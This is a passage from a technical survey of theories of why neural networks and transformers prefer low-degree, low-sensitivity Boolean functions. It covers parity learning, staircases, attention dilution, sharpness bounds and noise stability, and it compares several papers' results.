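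For linear targets, this preference can come from combining several layers with small initial weights. A frozen bit acts as a second constant term. Plain linear regression from small weights adjusts both terms at the same rate and splits the constant evenly between them, so it does not favour the lower degree. In a linear network with several layers and tiny initial weights, the threshold term of the last layer moves first, because its gradient does not pass through any other weight. The frozen bit affects the output only through weights that are still close to zero, and by the time these have grown, the threshold term has absorbed the constant. In experiments by Abbe and colleagues, the loss approached the influence as they added layers or shrank the initial weights.

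### Minimum-degree solutions on unseen inputs

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, extend the idea from a frozen bit to any excluded combination of a few bits. They define the minimum-degree interpolator as the real-valued function that fits the training data with the least Fourier weight at the highest degree. Ties are decided at the next degree down, and so on, which always leaves exactly one function.

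For example, let the target be x₁x₂ and exclude every string in which both bits are −1. The function x₁ + x₂ − 1 agrees with the target on the other three combinations and has degree 1. On the excluded combination, it gives −3 instead of +1.

Their main theorem covers a network with n input bits and one wide hidden layer of random, fixed neurons. For suitable activation functions, a random neuron's squared coefficient on a k-bit parity is of order 1/n^k, so fitting that parity takes output weights whose squares sum to order n^k. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the fit with the smallest weights, which avoids high-degree terms wherever the data allow. As n grows, the learned function approaches the minimum-degree interpolator. They also trained transformers on three targets with 15 input bits. In each case, the coefficients of the high-degree terms that lower-degree terms could replace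 were close to zero.

The preference weakens or disappears in several cases:

- **Activation function.** Neurons that square their input have no preference between degrees 1 and 2. With ReLU neurons the preference is weaker, because odd degrees from 3 upwards lose an extra factor of n.
- **Architecture and learning rate.** Fully connected networks with four hidden layers, and two-layer networks in the mean-field scaling, where neurons move far from their initial weights, kept part of the high-degree term. Large learning rates increased that part.
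- **Few irrelevant bits.** When a transformer's input consisted only of the four bits of a parity, one of them frozen, it almost recovered the true parity. With slightly longer inputs, it learned the 3-bit parity instead.
- **Causal masks.** With a causal mask, each position can use only earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues trained such transformers, without position labels, on the parity of the first two of 16 bits. With the first bit frozen, they learned 0.45 times the low-degree solution plus 0.55 times the true parity. With the second frozen, they learned the low-degree solution almost exactly. Adding position labels reduced the largest share of the true parity to 0.17.

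Where the preference does hold, it limits what a network can learn from incomplete data. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the minimum-degree interpolator never uses a bit that was constant in training. The interpolator therefore cannot recover a target that depends on such a bit.

### Staircases

A high-degree term can still be easy to learn if lower-degree terms lead up to it. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compare the parity of ten bits with the sum

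x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀.

A five-layer residual network with 30 input bits learned the sum to almost zero error, including the final 10-bit term, but the same network did no better than chance when trained on the parity alone. It learned the coefficients of the sum in order of degree, starting with the lowest.

A function has the staircase property if every set of two or more bits with a non-zero coefficient contains a set with one bit fewer whose coefficient is also non-zero. Once some neurons respond to x₁, adding a little of x₂ to their input produces the product x₁x₂, so the gradient strengthens their response to x₂. In an isolated 10-bit parity, adding one bit helps only if the neurons already respond to the other nine. Abbe and colleagues proved that, with a layer-by-layer training method and neurons that square their input, the number of steps and examples needed to learn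 a function with the staircase property grows only polynomially in n and the number of terms.

*The merged-staircase property* (2022) relaxes the condition, requiring only that the sets can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. This is necessary and nearly sufficient for two-layer networks in the mean-field scaling to learn a function of a few bits from a number of examples proportional to n. Majority on 3 bits meets the relaxed condition because its three single-bit terms can come first, adding one bit each, and the 3-bit term then adds none.

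An isolated parity can become a staircase when 1 and −1 are not equally likely in the input bits. If each bit has mean 1/2 instead of 0, we can write xᵢ = 1/2 + uᵢ, where uᵢ has mean zero. When we multiply out a 4-bit parity, each uᵢ has a coefficient of 1/8, however long the string. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) uses this effect to prove that about n² examples suffice for any function of a fixed number of bits, with high probability over randomly chosen biases. In the 2023 experiments by Abbe and colleagues, a network learned the parity of 30 bits when training began with strings that had few −1s and gradually added the rest. Without that order, the network failed even with 100,000 examples.

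### Hidden progress on isolated parities

Networks do learn isolated parities of a few bits from unbiased inputs. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 types of network on parities of k = 2 to 4 bits out of n = 10 to 30, with fresh examples at every step. For every combination of settings, there was a learning rate at which at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect test accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. This is close to the theoretical limit for methods that rely on noisy averages over the data, which need on the order of n^k such averages.

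The error stayed near chance for most of training and then dropped suddenly. This does not look like the result of a random search, which would sometimes succeed early, because none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights and much less on which examples the network saw.

The first gradient explains how the network finds the relevant bits. Suppose one ReLU neuron, with all its weights equal to 1, is trained to correlate with the parity of a set S of k bits. The gradient for bit i is, up to sign, the average of χ_S(x) · xᵢ over all strings, counting the product as 0 wherever the neuron is inactive. Multiplying by xᵢ leaves a parity of k−1 bits if i is in S and gives a parity of k+1 bits otherwise. The neuron is active when the sum of the bits is positive, so these averages are half the corresponding Fourier coefficients of majority, which shrink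 from degree k−1 to degree k+1 when k is small compared with n.

For 41 bits and k = 4, the gradient is 0.0016 for relevant bits and 0.00013 for the others. The difference identifies S, but reducing the random error in each estimate to 0.0016 takes about 190,000 examples. Barak and colleagues used this difference to prove that a two-layer ReLU network learns the parity for even k, with initial weights of −1 or +1 and batches of order n^k. Their experiments also succeeded with much smaller batches, which the proof does not cover.

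They explain the long plateau using a simpler network that multiplies k weighted sums. Each sum covers a separate group of bits, only one of which is relevant. If all weights start at 1, each relevant weight w grows at the rate w^(k−1) and the others stay fixed. With four groups of 100 bits, w must reach about 4.9 before the error falls to 49%, because until then the irrelevant bits mostly determine each sum. By my calculation from this growth law, that takes 96% of the time needed to reach zero error. The relevant weights keep growing throughout this period, although the error hardly changes.

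*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the choice of initial weights matters for large parities. For a neuron with Gaussian weights, the mean squared coefficient on a k-bit parity is below 8e^(−k/4). For the parity of all 101 bits, this is under 10^−10, compared with 0.006 for majority, which is a neuron with equal weights. The gradient can therefore be clear when the weights are equal but too small to detect when they are random.

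A wider network can tolerate less precise gradients. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) reports that a single neuron connected to all the bits identifies any k-bit parity in one step if the gradient's error is less than half the Fourier gap. A network with separate neurons for every set of k−1 bits tolerates an error that does not shrink as the number of bits grows. For 40 bits and k = 4, such a network needs 39,520 neurons.

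*Less Data, Faster Training* (2026) reports that networks learn sparse parities faster when they repeat a small dataset than when they train on a large one. The bits in a small sample are slightly unbalanced, which could provide a weak staircase. But the advantage remained after the bits were balanced, and unbalancing the bits in a large dataset did not close the gap, so the imbalance cannot be the whole explanation.

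Learning can also be slow without bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) gives a tree-shaped model of the n-bit parity in which no such minima obstruct descent. But from one half-trained state, every descending path has order at least n/2, so the loss is extremely flat at the start of each path.

### Where low degree and low average sensitivity part

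Degree and average sensitivity limit each other, so they broadly agree, and a network that adds higher degrees as it trains should become more sensitive. But exact degree can be misleading, since the OR of 40 bits has degree 40 but an average sensitivity of only 7 × 10^−11.

The frozen-bit experiments separate the two preferences more clearly. When a transformer is trained on a 4-bit parity with one bit frozen and enough irrelevant bits, it learns the parity of the other three bits, which has degree 3 and average sensitivity 3. Another function fits the training data equally well: it outputs this 3-bit parity when the frozen bit has its training value and a constant otherwise. Its average sensitivity is only 2, but its degree is 4. This result fits a preference for low degree and contradicts a preference for the lowest average sensitivity.

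Neither degree nor average sensitivity alone determines how quickly a network learns a target. Majority on 25 bits has degree 25 and average sensitivity 4.03, while a 4-bit parity has degree 4 and average sensitivity 4. Yet majority is much easier for gradient descent, because each of its bits has a single-bit coefficient of 0.16, which gives training a signal from the start. The parity has no single-bit terms. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) recounts a conjecture that fully connected networks need on the order of n^(k−1) steps on fresh examples to learn a parity of k out of n input bits, for k ≥ 2. For 4 bits out of 40, n^(k−1) is 64,000.

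## The view that attention makes highly sensitive functions rare and fragile

The two previous accounts cover many kinds of network, while the third concerns transformers. It tries to explain why training does not find weights that compute parity on long strings, even though some settings of a transformer's weights compute it for strings of any length. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built such a transformer by hand but failed to train one with the same architecture. According to this account, the weights that compute highly sensitive functions fill a tiny part of the space of all weights, and small changes to them stop the transformer from computing the function.

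### A transformer that computes parity

A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the string. In each layer, one or more attention heads add to each vector a weighted average of the vectors at all positions. A small feedforward network then transforms each vector separately.

Chiang and Cholak use two layers and add an extra token to the front of the string. The final vector of this token determines the output. Let n be the number of positions, including the extra token, and let k be the number of ones.

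1. In the first layer, every position takes the plain average over all positions, which gives k/n.
2. The feedforward network at position i compares k/n with i/n, which is part of the code that marks the position. It outputs 1/n if i = k and 0 otherwise.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other gives more weight to even positions. The difference between their averages is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

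For even n, the output is ±2·tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. With 99 bits and c = 1, its magnitude is about 0.00015, so the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.50004. In tests on strings of up to 1,000 bits, the network was always right, but with almost no confidence.

The weights also have to be very precise. The weight that produces k/n should equal 1. If it is 1.002 instead, a string with 500 ones gives 501/n, and the network computes the parity of 501 instead of 500. When Chiang and Cholak varied this weight, the loss oscillated so rapidly that gradient descent could hardly have recovered the solution. Training from random weights failed with every setting they tried.

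### One layer is not enough

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that no single-layer transformer can compute parity at every length. Their proof bounds the transformer's average sensitivity. If we fix the last bit, where the network produces its output, every other position adds a term to the attention average that depends only on the bit at that position, so the numerator and denominator of the average are both linear in the bits.

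The rest of the network is a calculation of fixed size on these ratios, so the answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of fixed-degree polynomials in the bits. By a 2014 theorem of Kane, the sign of such a polynomial has average sensitivity at most √n times a power of log n. Flipping a bit can change the answer only if it changes one of the signs, so the same kind of bound holds for the whole network. Majority comes within logarithmic factors of this limit, but parity has average sensitivity n.

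Kozachinskiy and colleagues also construct a transformer for parity that avoids the unusual features of earlier ones, such as Chiang and Cholak's position code i/n, which depends on the length of the string. The new network has four layers, uses ordinary softmax attention without layer normalisation, and works with or without a causal mask. Its attention scores peak at a position that reveals whether k is odd. But its position codes grow as i^10, so the code for position 100 includes a number of about 10^20. The construction proves that such a transformer exists, but gives no reason to expect training to find these weights.

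### How attention dilutes a single bit

Softmax turns attention scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If all n scores lie between −a and a, no position has a weight above e^(2a)/n. Flipping one bit therefore changes the weighted average at any other position by at most a constant times 1/n, and the feedforward network can increase this change by at most another constant factor.

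With any fixed number of layers, flipping one input bit still changes the output by only order 1/n, a bound Hahn proved in 2020. After the first layer, the vector at the flipped position has changed by a constant amount, but its weight in the next average is only of order 1/n. The vectors at the other positions all contribute to that average, but each has changed by only order 1/n.

The bound applies to dictators as well as parity, since it limits the effect of each bit. If the first position's score is 5 higher than all the others, its attention weight is 0.13 with 1,000 positions but only 0.0015 with 100,000. Chiang and Cholak found this dilution in trained networks. Transformers that learned to copy the first bit of 10-bit strings did hardly better than guessing on 1,000-bit strings.

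Multiplying the scores by log n solves this problem for dictators. A position with a score advantage of 1 then gets a weight of n/(2n−1), which is always above one half. With this change, even networks trained on 10-bit strings copied the first bit of 1,000-bit strings perfectly. Parity is harder because it depends on every bit, and attention cannot give every position a large weight at once.

### How layer normalisation can restore it

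At each position, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's d entries and divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is their variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the entries are almost equal, this greatly magnifies the differences between them. Chiang and Cholak use this to make their parity network confident. They add a layer that produces the vector (s, −s, 0, …, 0), where s is the network's tiny original output. With ε = 0, normalisation turns the first entry into √(d/2) or −√(d/2), however small s is. With ε = 10^−5, the value in their training runs, one normalisation can magnify differences by at most a factor of 316, and the network's confidence still fades on long strings.

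Hahn and Rofin prove that a highly sensitive transformer needs either this kind of amplification or large weights. For each layer, they take the largest factor by which normalisation multiplies any position's vector and add 1. The product over all layers is the amplification B(x) on the string x. Their Corollary 5 states that

C · (the average of B(x)² over all strings) ≥ AS(f)/√(n log n) − H/n,

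where H is the number of heads per layer and C depends on the size of the weights but not on n. The table gives the first term on the right for three functions.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Term for n = 100 | Term for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | n | 4.7 | 33 |
| Majority | about 0.8√n | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Dictator | 1 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

For parity, the term grows without limit, so either the amplification or the weights must grow with the length of the string. Majority and dictators need no such growth on average. Majority needs amplification on strings where one side wins by a single vote, and B(x)² grows roughly as √n on those strings. But they make up only about 1.6/√n of the total, so the average can stay bounded.

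Unlike Hahn's earlier bound, this one is consistent with transformers learning dictators, because C does not depend on the attention scores in the first layer. For any given position, the others can be ranked by how much attention they would get from it if all bits were equal. One of the two bit values attracts more attention, and in a random string about half the positions have it. The q-th position in the ranking therefore shares attention with about q/2 positions that attract at least as much, which limits its weight to order 1/q. These limits add up to order log n, so the n possible bit flips together shift the attention by only order log n, however large the scores are. The string of all zeros can be an exception, because flipping any bit redirects the attention if ones attract nearly all of it. This is how a single layer can compute OR, but such strings are rare enough not to affect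 the average.

Corollary 5 predicts a trend but gives no useful limit at practical lengths, because C contains a factor that grows exponentially with the width times the attention weights of the later layers. For two layers, width 64 and a key–query matrix of norm 1, this factor alone is e^256, or about 10^111.

Majority and parity differ much less in how easily we can write them down. We can call a one "late" if more than half of all the ones in the string lie at or before it. A string has an odd number of ones exactly when more than half of its ones are late. With three ones, the second and third are late. With two ones, only the second is, which is not more than half. Parity is therefore a majority of majorities. Hahn and Rofin point out that many descriptions of what transformers can express allow such nesting, and so cannot explain why majority is easy for transformers and parity is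 hard. Average sensitivity does distinguish them, because each majority contributes a factor of order √n and the two factors multiply to n.

### Why small changes to the weights destroy parity

The second main result of Hahn and Rofin, Theorem 6, concerns sharpness. They add a random vector of length ρ to the weights and measure the mean squared change in the output over random strings and random directions. For a transformer with outputs of −1 and +1 whose width is more than 12 times its number of layers, they let n go to infinity first and then let ρ shrink to zero. In this limit,

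sharpness ≥ AS(f)/n − (a term that shrinks exponentially with the width).

For parity, the right side is close to 1, which is also the mean squared error of a network that always outputs 0. The network fails on long enough strings, however small the change to its weights. For majority and dictators, AS(f)/n tends to zero, so the theorem gives no lower bound.

The proof uses the fact that strong amplification requires vectors with almost equal entries. A small random change to the weights usually moves the vectors away from this condition, so the amplification drops and the changed network computes a function g with AS(g)/n close to zero. If the target is parity, the Fourier formula shows that g must be far from it. The set S of all n bits contributes n · ĝ(S)² to the average sensitivity of g, so ĝ(S)² is at most AS(g)/n. Parity has a coefficient of 1 on S, so the two functions are almost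 uncorrelated and their mean squared difference is at least about 1.

This could explain why transformers that learn parity on short strings fail on longer ones, even though solutions for all lengths exist. Training would have to find the exact weights, because any small error eventually matters as the strings get longer.

Hahn and Rofin tested the prediction on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten training runs for each function and length. They measured sharpness by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly increased. These results exclude runs that did not converge. In 39 successful runs on the parity of 25 bits, the loss stayed high for a long time, then fell suddenly as sharpness jumped.

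They also tested whether flatness is related to how transformers fill in missing data. They trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings of 10 bits, with labels from random functions. The learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the targets, and it was lowest with the fewest training strings. They then trained new transformers on the complete tables of both the targets and the learned functions. The solutions for the learned functions were flatter than those for the targets. This fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that flatness caused the original transformers to learn less sensitive functions.

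Theorem 6 describes the loss around a solution, not the path training takes. Hahn and Rofin acknowledge this, and that the relation between sharpness and generalisation is not straightforward in practice. The theorem also requires C to stay bounded as n grows, so it does not cover the four-layer parity network, whose position codes grow without limit.

### Degree, weight norms and curvature

In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) study curvature at finite lengths. Their targets are sums of ω parities of exactly D bits each, with positive coefficients and ω no larger than the string length. They build a transformer for such a target by hand. In its first layer, each of ω positions averages the D bits of one parity. The average is one of the fractions 0, 1/D, 2/D, …, 1, and the feedforward network maps successive fractions alternately to 1 and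 0. A second attention layer adds up the results.

As D grows, the feedforward network's output must alternate more often between the same two values over the same range, so its slopes become steeper and small errors in the weights matter more. Lintilhac and Shaikh measure this by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. Adding small random noise of variance σ² to every weight raises the loss by about σ²/2 times the trace. They prove that the trace is at most of order ωD³ in their construction. The sum of the squared weights is at most of order D³ + ωD · (log T)², where T is the length of the string.

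Lintilhac and Shaikh put both quantities into a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits a network's error on new strings if its weights are small and its minimum is flat. The bound holds for any network that fits the training data and whose weight norm and curvature are no larger than those of the hand-built network. They assume that training finds such a network, and their measurements support this. On 20-bit strings with D from 1 to 5, trained networks had norms and curvature roughly a hundred times lower than the hand-built network.

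The fully proved version of the bound is very weak. For ten parities of 2 bits on 20-bit strings, it needs about 2 billion examples to be informative, although there are only about a million different strings. If a measured value replaces the loosest term, 8,192 examples are enough. In experiments with 8,192 examples, the gap between training and test error grew faster than linearly with D, and more steeply when ω was larger. However, degree-5 functions that a network failed to learn were replaced with others, so the hardest cases may be missing from the results.

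For these targets, average sensitivity equals D times the variance, so the dependence on D supports a link between sensitivity and poor generalisation. But ω also affected the gap, and changing the number of parities while keeping the variance fixed does not change the average sensitivity.

### Parity with intermediate steps

Transformers can compute parity much more easily if they write down intermediate results. Let t₁ be the first bit, and let each later tᵢ be the parity of the bit xᵢ and the previous result tᵢ₋₁. The last result is the parity of the whole string. Each step after the first depends on only two bits, so its average sensitivity is 2 however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step also stays bounded for any finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states.

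Theorem 6 then no longer implies that the minimum must be sharp. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer on all the intermediate parities and found that sharpness increased little with string length and was still low at lengths of around 300. However, this approach needs more sequential steps for longer strings, and the training data must contain the intermediate results.

Intermediate steps also improve the bound of Lintilhac and Shaikh. With them, every step is a parity of 2 bits. If each step fails with probability p, a chain of T steps fails with probability at most Tp, which grows about linearly with T. Without them, the target is a single parity of degree T, and the bound grows exponentially with T because T multiplies terms in its exponent. Both bounds are upper limits on the error, so comparing them does not prove that learning parity in one pass must fail.

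### Random transformers have inputs of sensitivity 0

Kövér and colleagues ask how much of the weight space sensitive functions occupy, which is a question about the prior over functions. They look at the whole sensitivity profile, not just its average. Because they require a fixed margin ξ on either side of zero, flipping an input bit can change the answer only if it moves the output by at least 2ξ.

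The main theorem is for ε = 0, where amplification has no fixed limit. For a fixed string x, flipping bit i changes the output by at most a constant times B(x) · B(x⊕i)/n, so a large change on a long string needs strong amplification. Strong amplification needs a vector with almost equal entries, but each layer makes this unlikely by adding a vector of random biases to every position just before normalisation. If the D biases are uniform between −1 and 1, the standard deviation of the resulting entries is below η with probability at most (√D · η)^(D−1). For D = 64 and η = 0.01, which would allow amplification by a factor of 100, this bound is about 10^−69.

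A random transformer is therefore very unlikely to respond to any single flip of a given long string. Kövér and colleagues add up the small probabilities of exceptions over many strings and all lengths. They conclude that with probability 1, from some length onwards, a random transformer with L layers has at least

n^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity 0. For width 64 and two layers, this is n^10.75. The theorem guarantees even one such string only if D is at least 10L + 1. It holds for weights drawn uniformly from a bounded region and for some Gaussian distributions.

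A uniformly random Boolean function has, on average, one string of sensitivity 0 and one of sensitivity n. The number of strings with sensitivity 0 approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so the probability that there is at least one is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, compared with 1 for random transformers on long enough strings.

Parity has no inputs of sensitivity 0, so the weights that compute it with a fixed margin at all lengths have volume zero. They also have probability zero under any distribution obtained by conditioning the random weights on training data. The weights that compute parity at any one length can still have positive volume, so the theorem does not rule out learning the parity of 25 bits.

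Kövér and colleagues tested random transformers on 100-bit strings, using two to six layers and drawing the weights from four distributions. Under all four, most strings had sensitivity 0 or close to it. The true number of strings with sensitivity 0 may therefore grow exponentially with n, not just polynomially.

### Very long strings rule out dictators too

Like full parity, dictators and parities of k bits have no inputs of sensitivity 0, so the theorem applies to them too. Yet transformers learn dictators easily, and Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers that learned a parity of 4 out of 40 bits.

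There is no contradiction, because the theorem applies only from some unknown length onwards. The case ε > 0 suggests how large that length can be. For this case, Kövér and colleagues prove that no fixed transformer can compute any non-constant function with a fixed margin at arbitrarily long lengths. With two layers and ε = 10^−5, the amplification is at most about 10^5 on each string, so flipping one bit has an effect of at most a constant times 10^10/n. This bound is not restrictive until the string has billions of bits. The result also does not apply if the attention scores are multiplied by log n, because the proof assumes bounded scores.

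Kövér and colleagues conjecture that majority is different because it has exponentially many inputs of sensitivity 0. They propose that the weights computing it with a fixed margin ξ at all lengths have positive volume. But this conflicts with an earlier step in their proof, at least when D is larger than 2L + 1. Suppose that for each length n we pick a string with a one-vote majority and flip a bit that changes the winner. By that earlier step, the probability that this flip moves a random transformer's output by at least 2ξ tends to zero as n grows. If the weights computing majority at every length had positive volume, this probability could not fall below their share of the weight space. The same argument applies to any function that is not constant on long strings. In the limit, the number of inputs with sensitivity 0 therefore does not separate majority from parity.

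The functions do differ at practical lengths. Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on 100-bit strings. All those trained on the first bit or majority learned the function perfectly, while those trained on parity did not reach its sensitivity profile. These results agree with the functions' average sensitivities, which are 1, about 8 and 100. They do not agree with the number of inputs with sensitivity 0, which is zero for both the first bit and parity. But average sensitivity does not fully predict the results either. Transformers trained on parities of 5 of the 100 bits showed a similar pattern to those trained on full parity, although a 5-bit parity has a lower average sensitivity than majority.

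## The objection that average sensitivity is the wrong summary

Functions with very different Fourier weights can have the same average sensitivity, and the weights affect how hard a function is to learn. Critics of average sensitivity therefore expect cases like the 5-bit parity, which was harder for transformers to learn than majority.

### Two functions with the same average sensitivity

The parity of 4 bits and majority on 25 bits have nearly the same average sensitivity, 4 and 4.03, but their Fourier weight is distributed differently. All of the parity's weight is on one set of 4 bits. Majority has 65% of its weight on single bits, 11% on sets of three, 5% on sets of five, and 18% on larger sets. As the number of bits grows, majority's share on single bits falls towards 2/π, or about 64%. According to O'Donnell's lecture notes, a function whose single-bit coefficients are all small cannot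 have much more than 2/π of its weight on single bits.

The two averages agree because average sensitivity multiplies each weight by its degree. The parity of all 25 bits has 2.6% of majority's weight, but it contributes 25 × 0.026 = 0.65 to the average sensitivity, as much as all the single bits together. Degrees above 13 have 9% of the weight and supply almost half of the average sensitivity. A learner can ignore these high-degree terms, because the sign of the sum of the single-bit terms alone is the majority function.

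The statistical-query model, which Zhao credits to Kearns, helps quantify the difference in difficulty. In this model, a learner chooses a function of the string and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over all inputs, with an error of up to τ. The learner has no access to individual examples.

Suppose the target is the parity of an unknown set S of k out of n bits. Since the label is +1 or −1, every query is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the label, which the learner can compute itself, and the label times some function g of the string. The average of the second part is g's Fourier coefficient on S. By Parseval's theorem, g has at most 1/τ² coefficients of size τ or more. If the coefficient on S is not one of these, 0 is an acceptable answer, so each query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. Estimating one average to within τ takes on the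 order of 1/τ² examples. The total work is therefore at least on the order of the number of candidates, C(n, k), which grows as n^k for fixed k.

For 4 out of 1,000 bits, there are 4 × 10^10 candidates. If the target is instead the majority of 25 unknown bits out of 1,000, the learner can query each bit's correlation with the label, which is 0.16 for relevant bits and 0 for the others. A tolerance of 0.08 is enough to distinguish them, so the total is about 1,000/0.08², or 160,000.

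Gradient descent on the squared error faces a similar limit if it uses noisy averages over all inputs. Zhao shows that the only unknown part of the gradient is the correlation of the label with functions of the input. But the limit does not apply to learners that use individual examples. Without label noise, each example of a parity gives a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination can find the hidden set from little more than n examples.

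### How noise stability separates them

Noise stability is the average of f(x) · f(y), where y is a copy of the random string x in which each bit has flipped with probability δ. Each product xᵢyᵢ averages ρ = 1 − 2δ, so the parity of k bits has noise stability ρ^k, and the Fourier formula is

Stab_δ(f) = Σ ρ^|S| · f̂(S)², over all sets S of bits.

The probability that the noise changes the output, called the noise sensitivity, is (1 − Stab_δ(f))/2. The table gives it for the two functions.

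| Chance of flipping each bit | Parity of 4 bits | Majority on 25 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 19.6% |
| 25% | 46.9% | 33.0% |
| 40% | 49.9% | 43.5% |

The functions respond almost equally to weak noise but differently to stronger noise. O'Donnell explains this using the slope of noise stability as a function of ρ. The slope equals the average sensitivity at ρ = 1, where there is no noise, and the weight at degree 1 at ρ = 0, where y is independent of x. Average sensitivity therefore describes only the response to very weak noise.

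On long inputs, two functions with the same average sensitivity can respond very differently to noise. The average sensitivity of majority grows as √n, but 10% noise changes its output about 20% of the time however long the input is. On 10,001 bits, majority has an average sensitivity of 80. A parity of 80 bits has the same average sensitivity, but 10% noise makes its output almost independent of the original output.

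Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz proved in *Noise stability of functions with low influences* that among balanced functions in which no bit has much influence, none is much more stable than majority. The theorem has to exclude influential bits because dictators are more stable than majority, as *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) notes. Majority also has the highest average sensitivity of any monotone function. Among balanced monotone functions without influential bits, majority is therefore the most complex by average sensitivity but close to the simplest by noise stability.

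The tribes function with 32 groups of 5 bits shows the same reversal. It has a much lower average sensitivity than majority on 160 bits, yet 10% noise changes its output 25% of the time, compared with 20% for majority.

This matters for neural networks because a neuron with a yes-or-no output is a weighted majority. In *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority*, Peres proved that noise changes the output of any weighted majority with probability at most on the order of √δ, whatever the number of bits. If a network combines k such neurons, its output can change only if the output of at least one neuron changes, so the probability is at most on the order of k√δ. From this, Zhao derives that the low-degree algorithm learns an AND of k neurons with error ε in time n^(O(k²/ε²)), which is polynomial in n for fixed k and ε. The average sensitivity of such a network can be of order √n even for k = 1,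 so the bound based on average sensitivity has an exponent that grows with √n. *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025) also uses noise sensitivity to show that random networks of spiking neurons have most of their Fourier weight at low degrees.

### Measurements on language models

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida apply the objection to language models in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*. They measured the influence of each token in GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma on sequences of 256 tokens. A token can't be flipped like a bit, so they used the average absolute derivative of the output with respect to the token's embedding, the vector that represents it. Every token had some influence, but only 5 to 10 had at least a tenth of the total each, and the first and last tokens had the most. They calculate that Friedgut's theorem allows up to 1,024 tokens with a tenth of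 the total, so they conclude that average sensitivity does not explain why so few tokens matter.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. The influences add up to the total, so no function can have more than ten inputs that each have at least a tenth of the total. The figure of 1,024 is also larger than the number of tokens. Friedgut's theorem limits the number of bits in a nearby junta, not the number of bits above some level of influence.

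The measurements do show that influence is concentrated. If all tokens had equal influence, each would have 0.4% of the total, but here at least five tokens together have half or more. Average sensitivity does not reveal this because it is only the total. The individual influences do, and adding them up gives the average sensitivity.

Haris and colleagues also calculated upper limits on the Fourier weight at degrees of 15 and above, using each measure in turn.

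| Model | Limit from average sensitivity | Limit from noise stability | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.19 | 0.02 | 9.5 |
| GPT-2 | 0.003 | 0.0005 | 6 |
| Gemma | 0.043 | 0.0157 | 2.7 |
| BERT | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2 |

Noise stability gives the lower limit for every model. Haris and colleagues did not measure the weight itself, so the table does not show how close either limit is to the true value.

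### Deriving the limit from noise stability

The limit from noise stability rests on a lemma that we can derive from the Fourier formula. Suppose the squared coefficients of f add up to 1 and its noise stability is 1 − λ. Subtracting the formula from 1 gives

λ = Σ (1 − ρ^|S|) · f̂(S)², over all sets S.

No term is negative, and each set of T or more bits contributes at least 1 − ρ^T times its weight. Therefore

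weight at degree T or more ≤ λ/(1 − ρ^T).

This is at most ε if ρ^T ≤ 1 − λ/ε. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln ρ, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, we get

T ≥ ln(1 − λ/ε)/ln ρ.

For ρ = 0.8, λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, this requires T ≥ 3.1, so at most 20% of the weight is at degree 4 or more. The main text of Haris and colleagues' paper has the logarithm of 1 − λ/ε to base 1/ρ, which reverses the sign and gives T ≥ −3.1. With that bound, T could be 0 and the function's total weight would be at most 20%, which is impossible. The appendix gives the correct formula and proves it.

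As the noise becomes weaker, λ/(1 − ρ^T) approaches AS(f)/T, the upper bound from average sensitivity. Noise stability therefore never gives a worse bound when the noise level is chosen optimally, but it can when the noise level is fixed. For example, majority on 25 bits has 9% of its weight at degrees of 15 and above. Average sensitivity gives a bound of 27%, while noise stability at 10% noise gives 41%. For majority on 10,001 bits, the true figure is 14%. Noise stability gives a bound of 42%, while average sensitivity gives 530%, which is uninformative because the figure cannot exceed 100%.

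Haris and colleagues also prefer noise stability because it extends to real-valued inputs. There, they add Gaussian noise instead of flipping bits, and Hermite polynomials replace parities. The Fourier formula and the lemma keep the same form.

But average sensitivity extends in the same way. O'Donnell writes it as the mean squared length of a discrete gradient, and the slope of Gaussian noise stability at ρ = 1 is the mean squared length of the ordinary gradient. Noise stability also has the problem of scale, since doubling every output quadruples the noise stability unless we divide by the mean square. This problem affected Haris and colleagues' own theory of deep transformers. They predicted that noise stability would settle at a positive value as layers were added, but in their experiments it fell to zero when each layer shrank its output.

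### Training for noise stability

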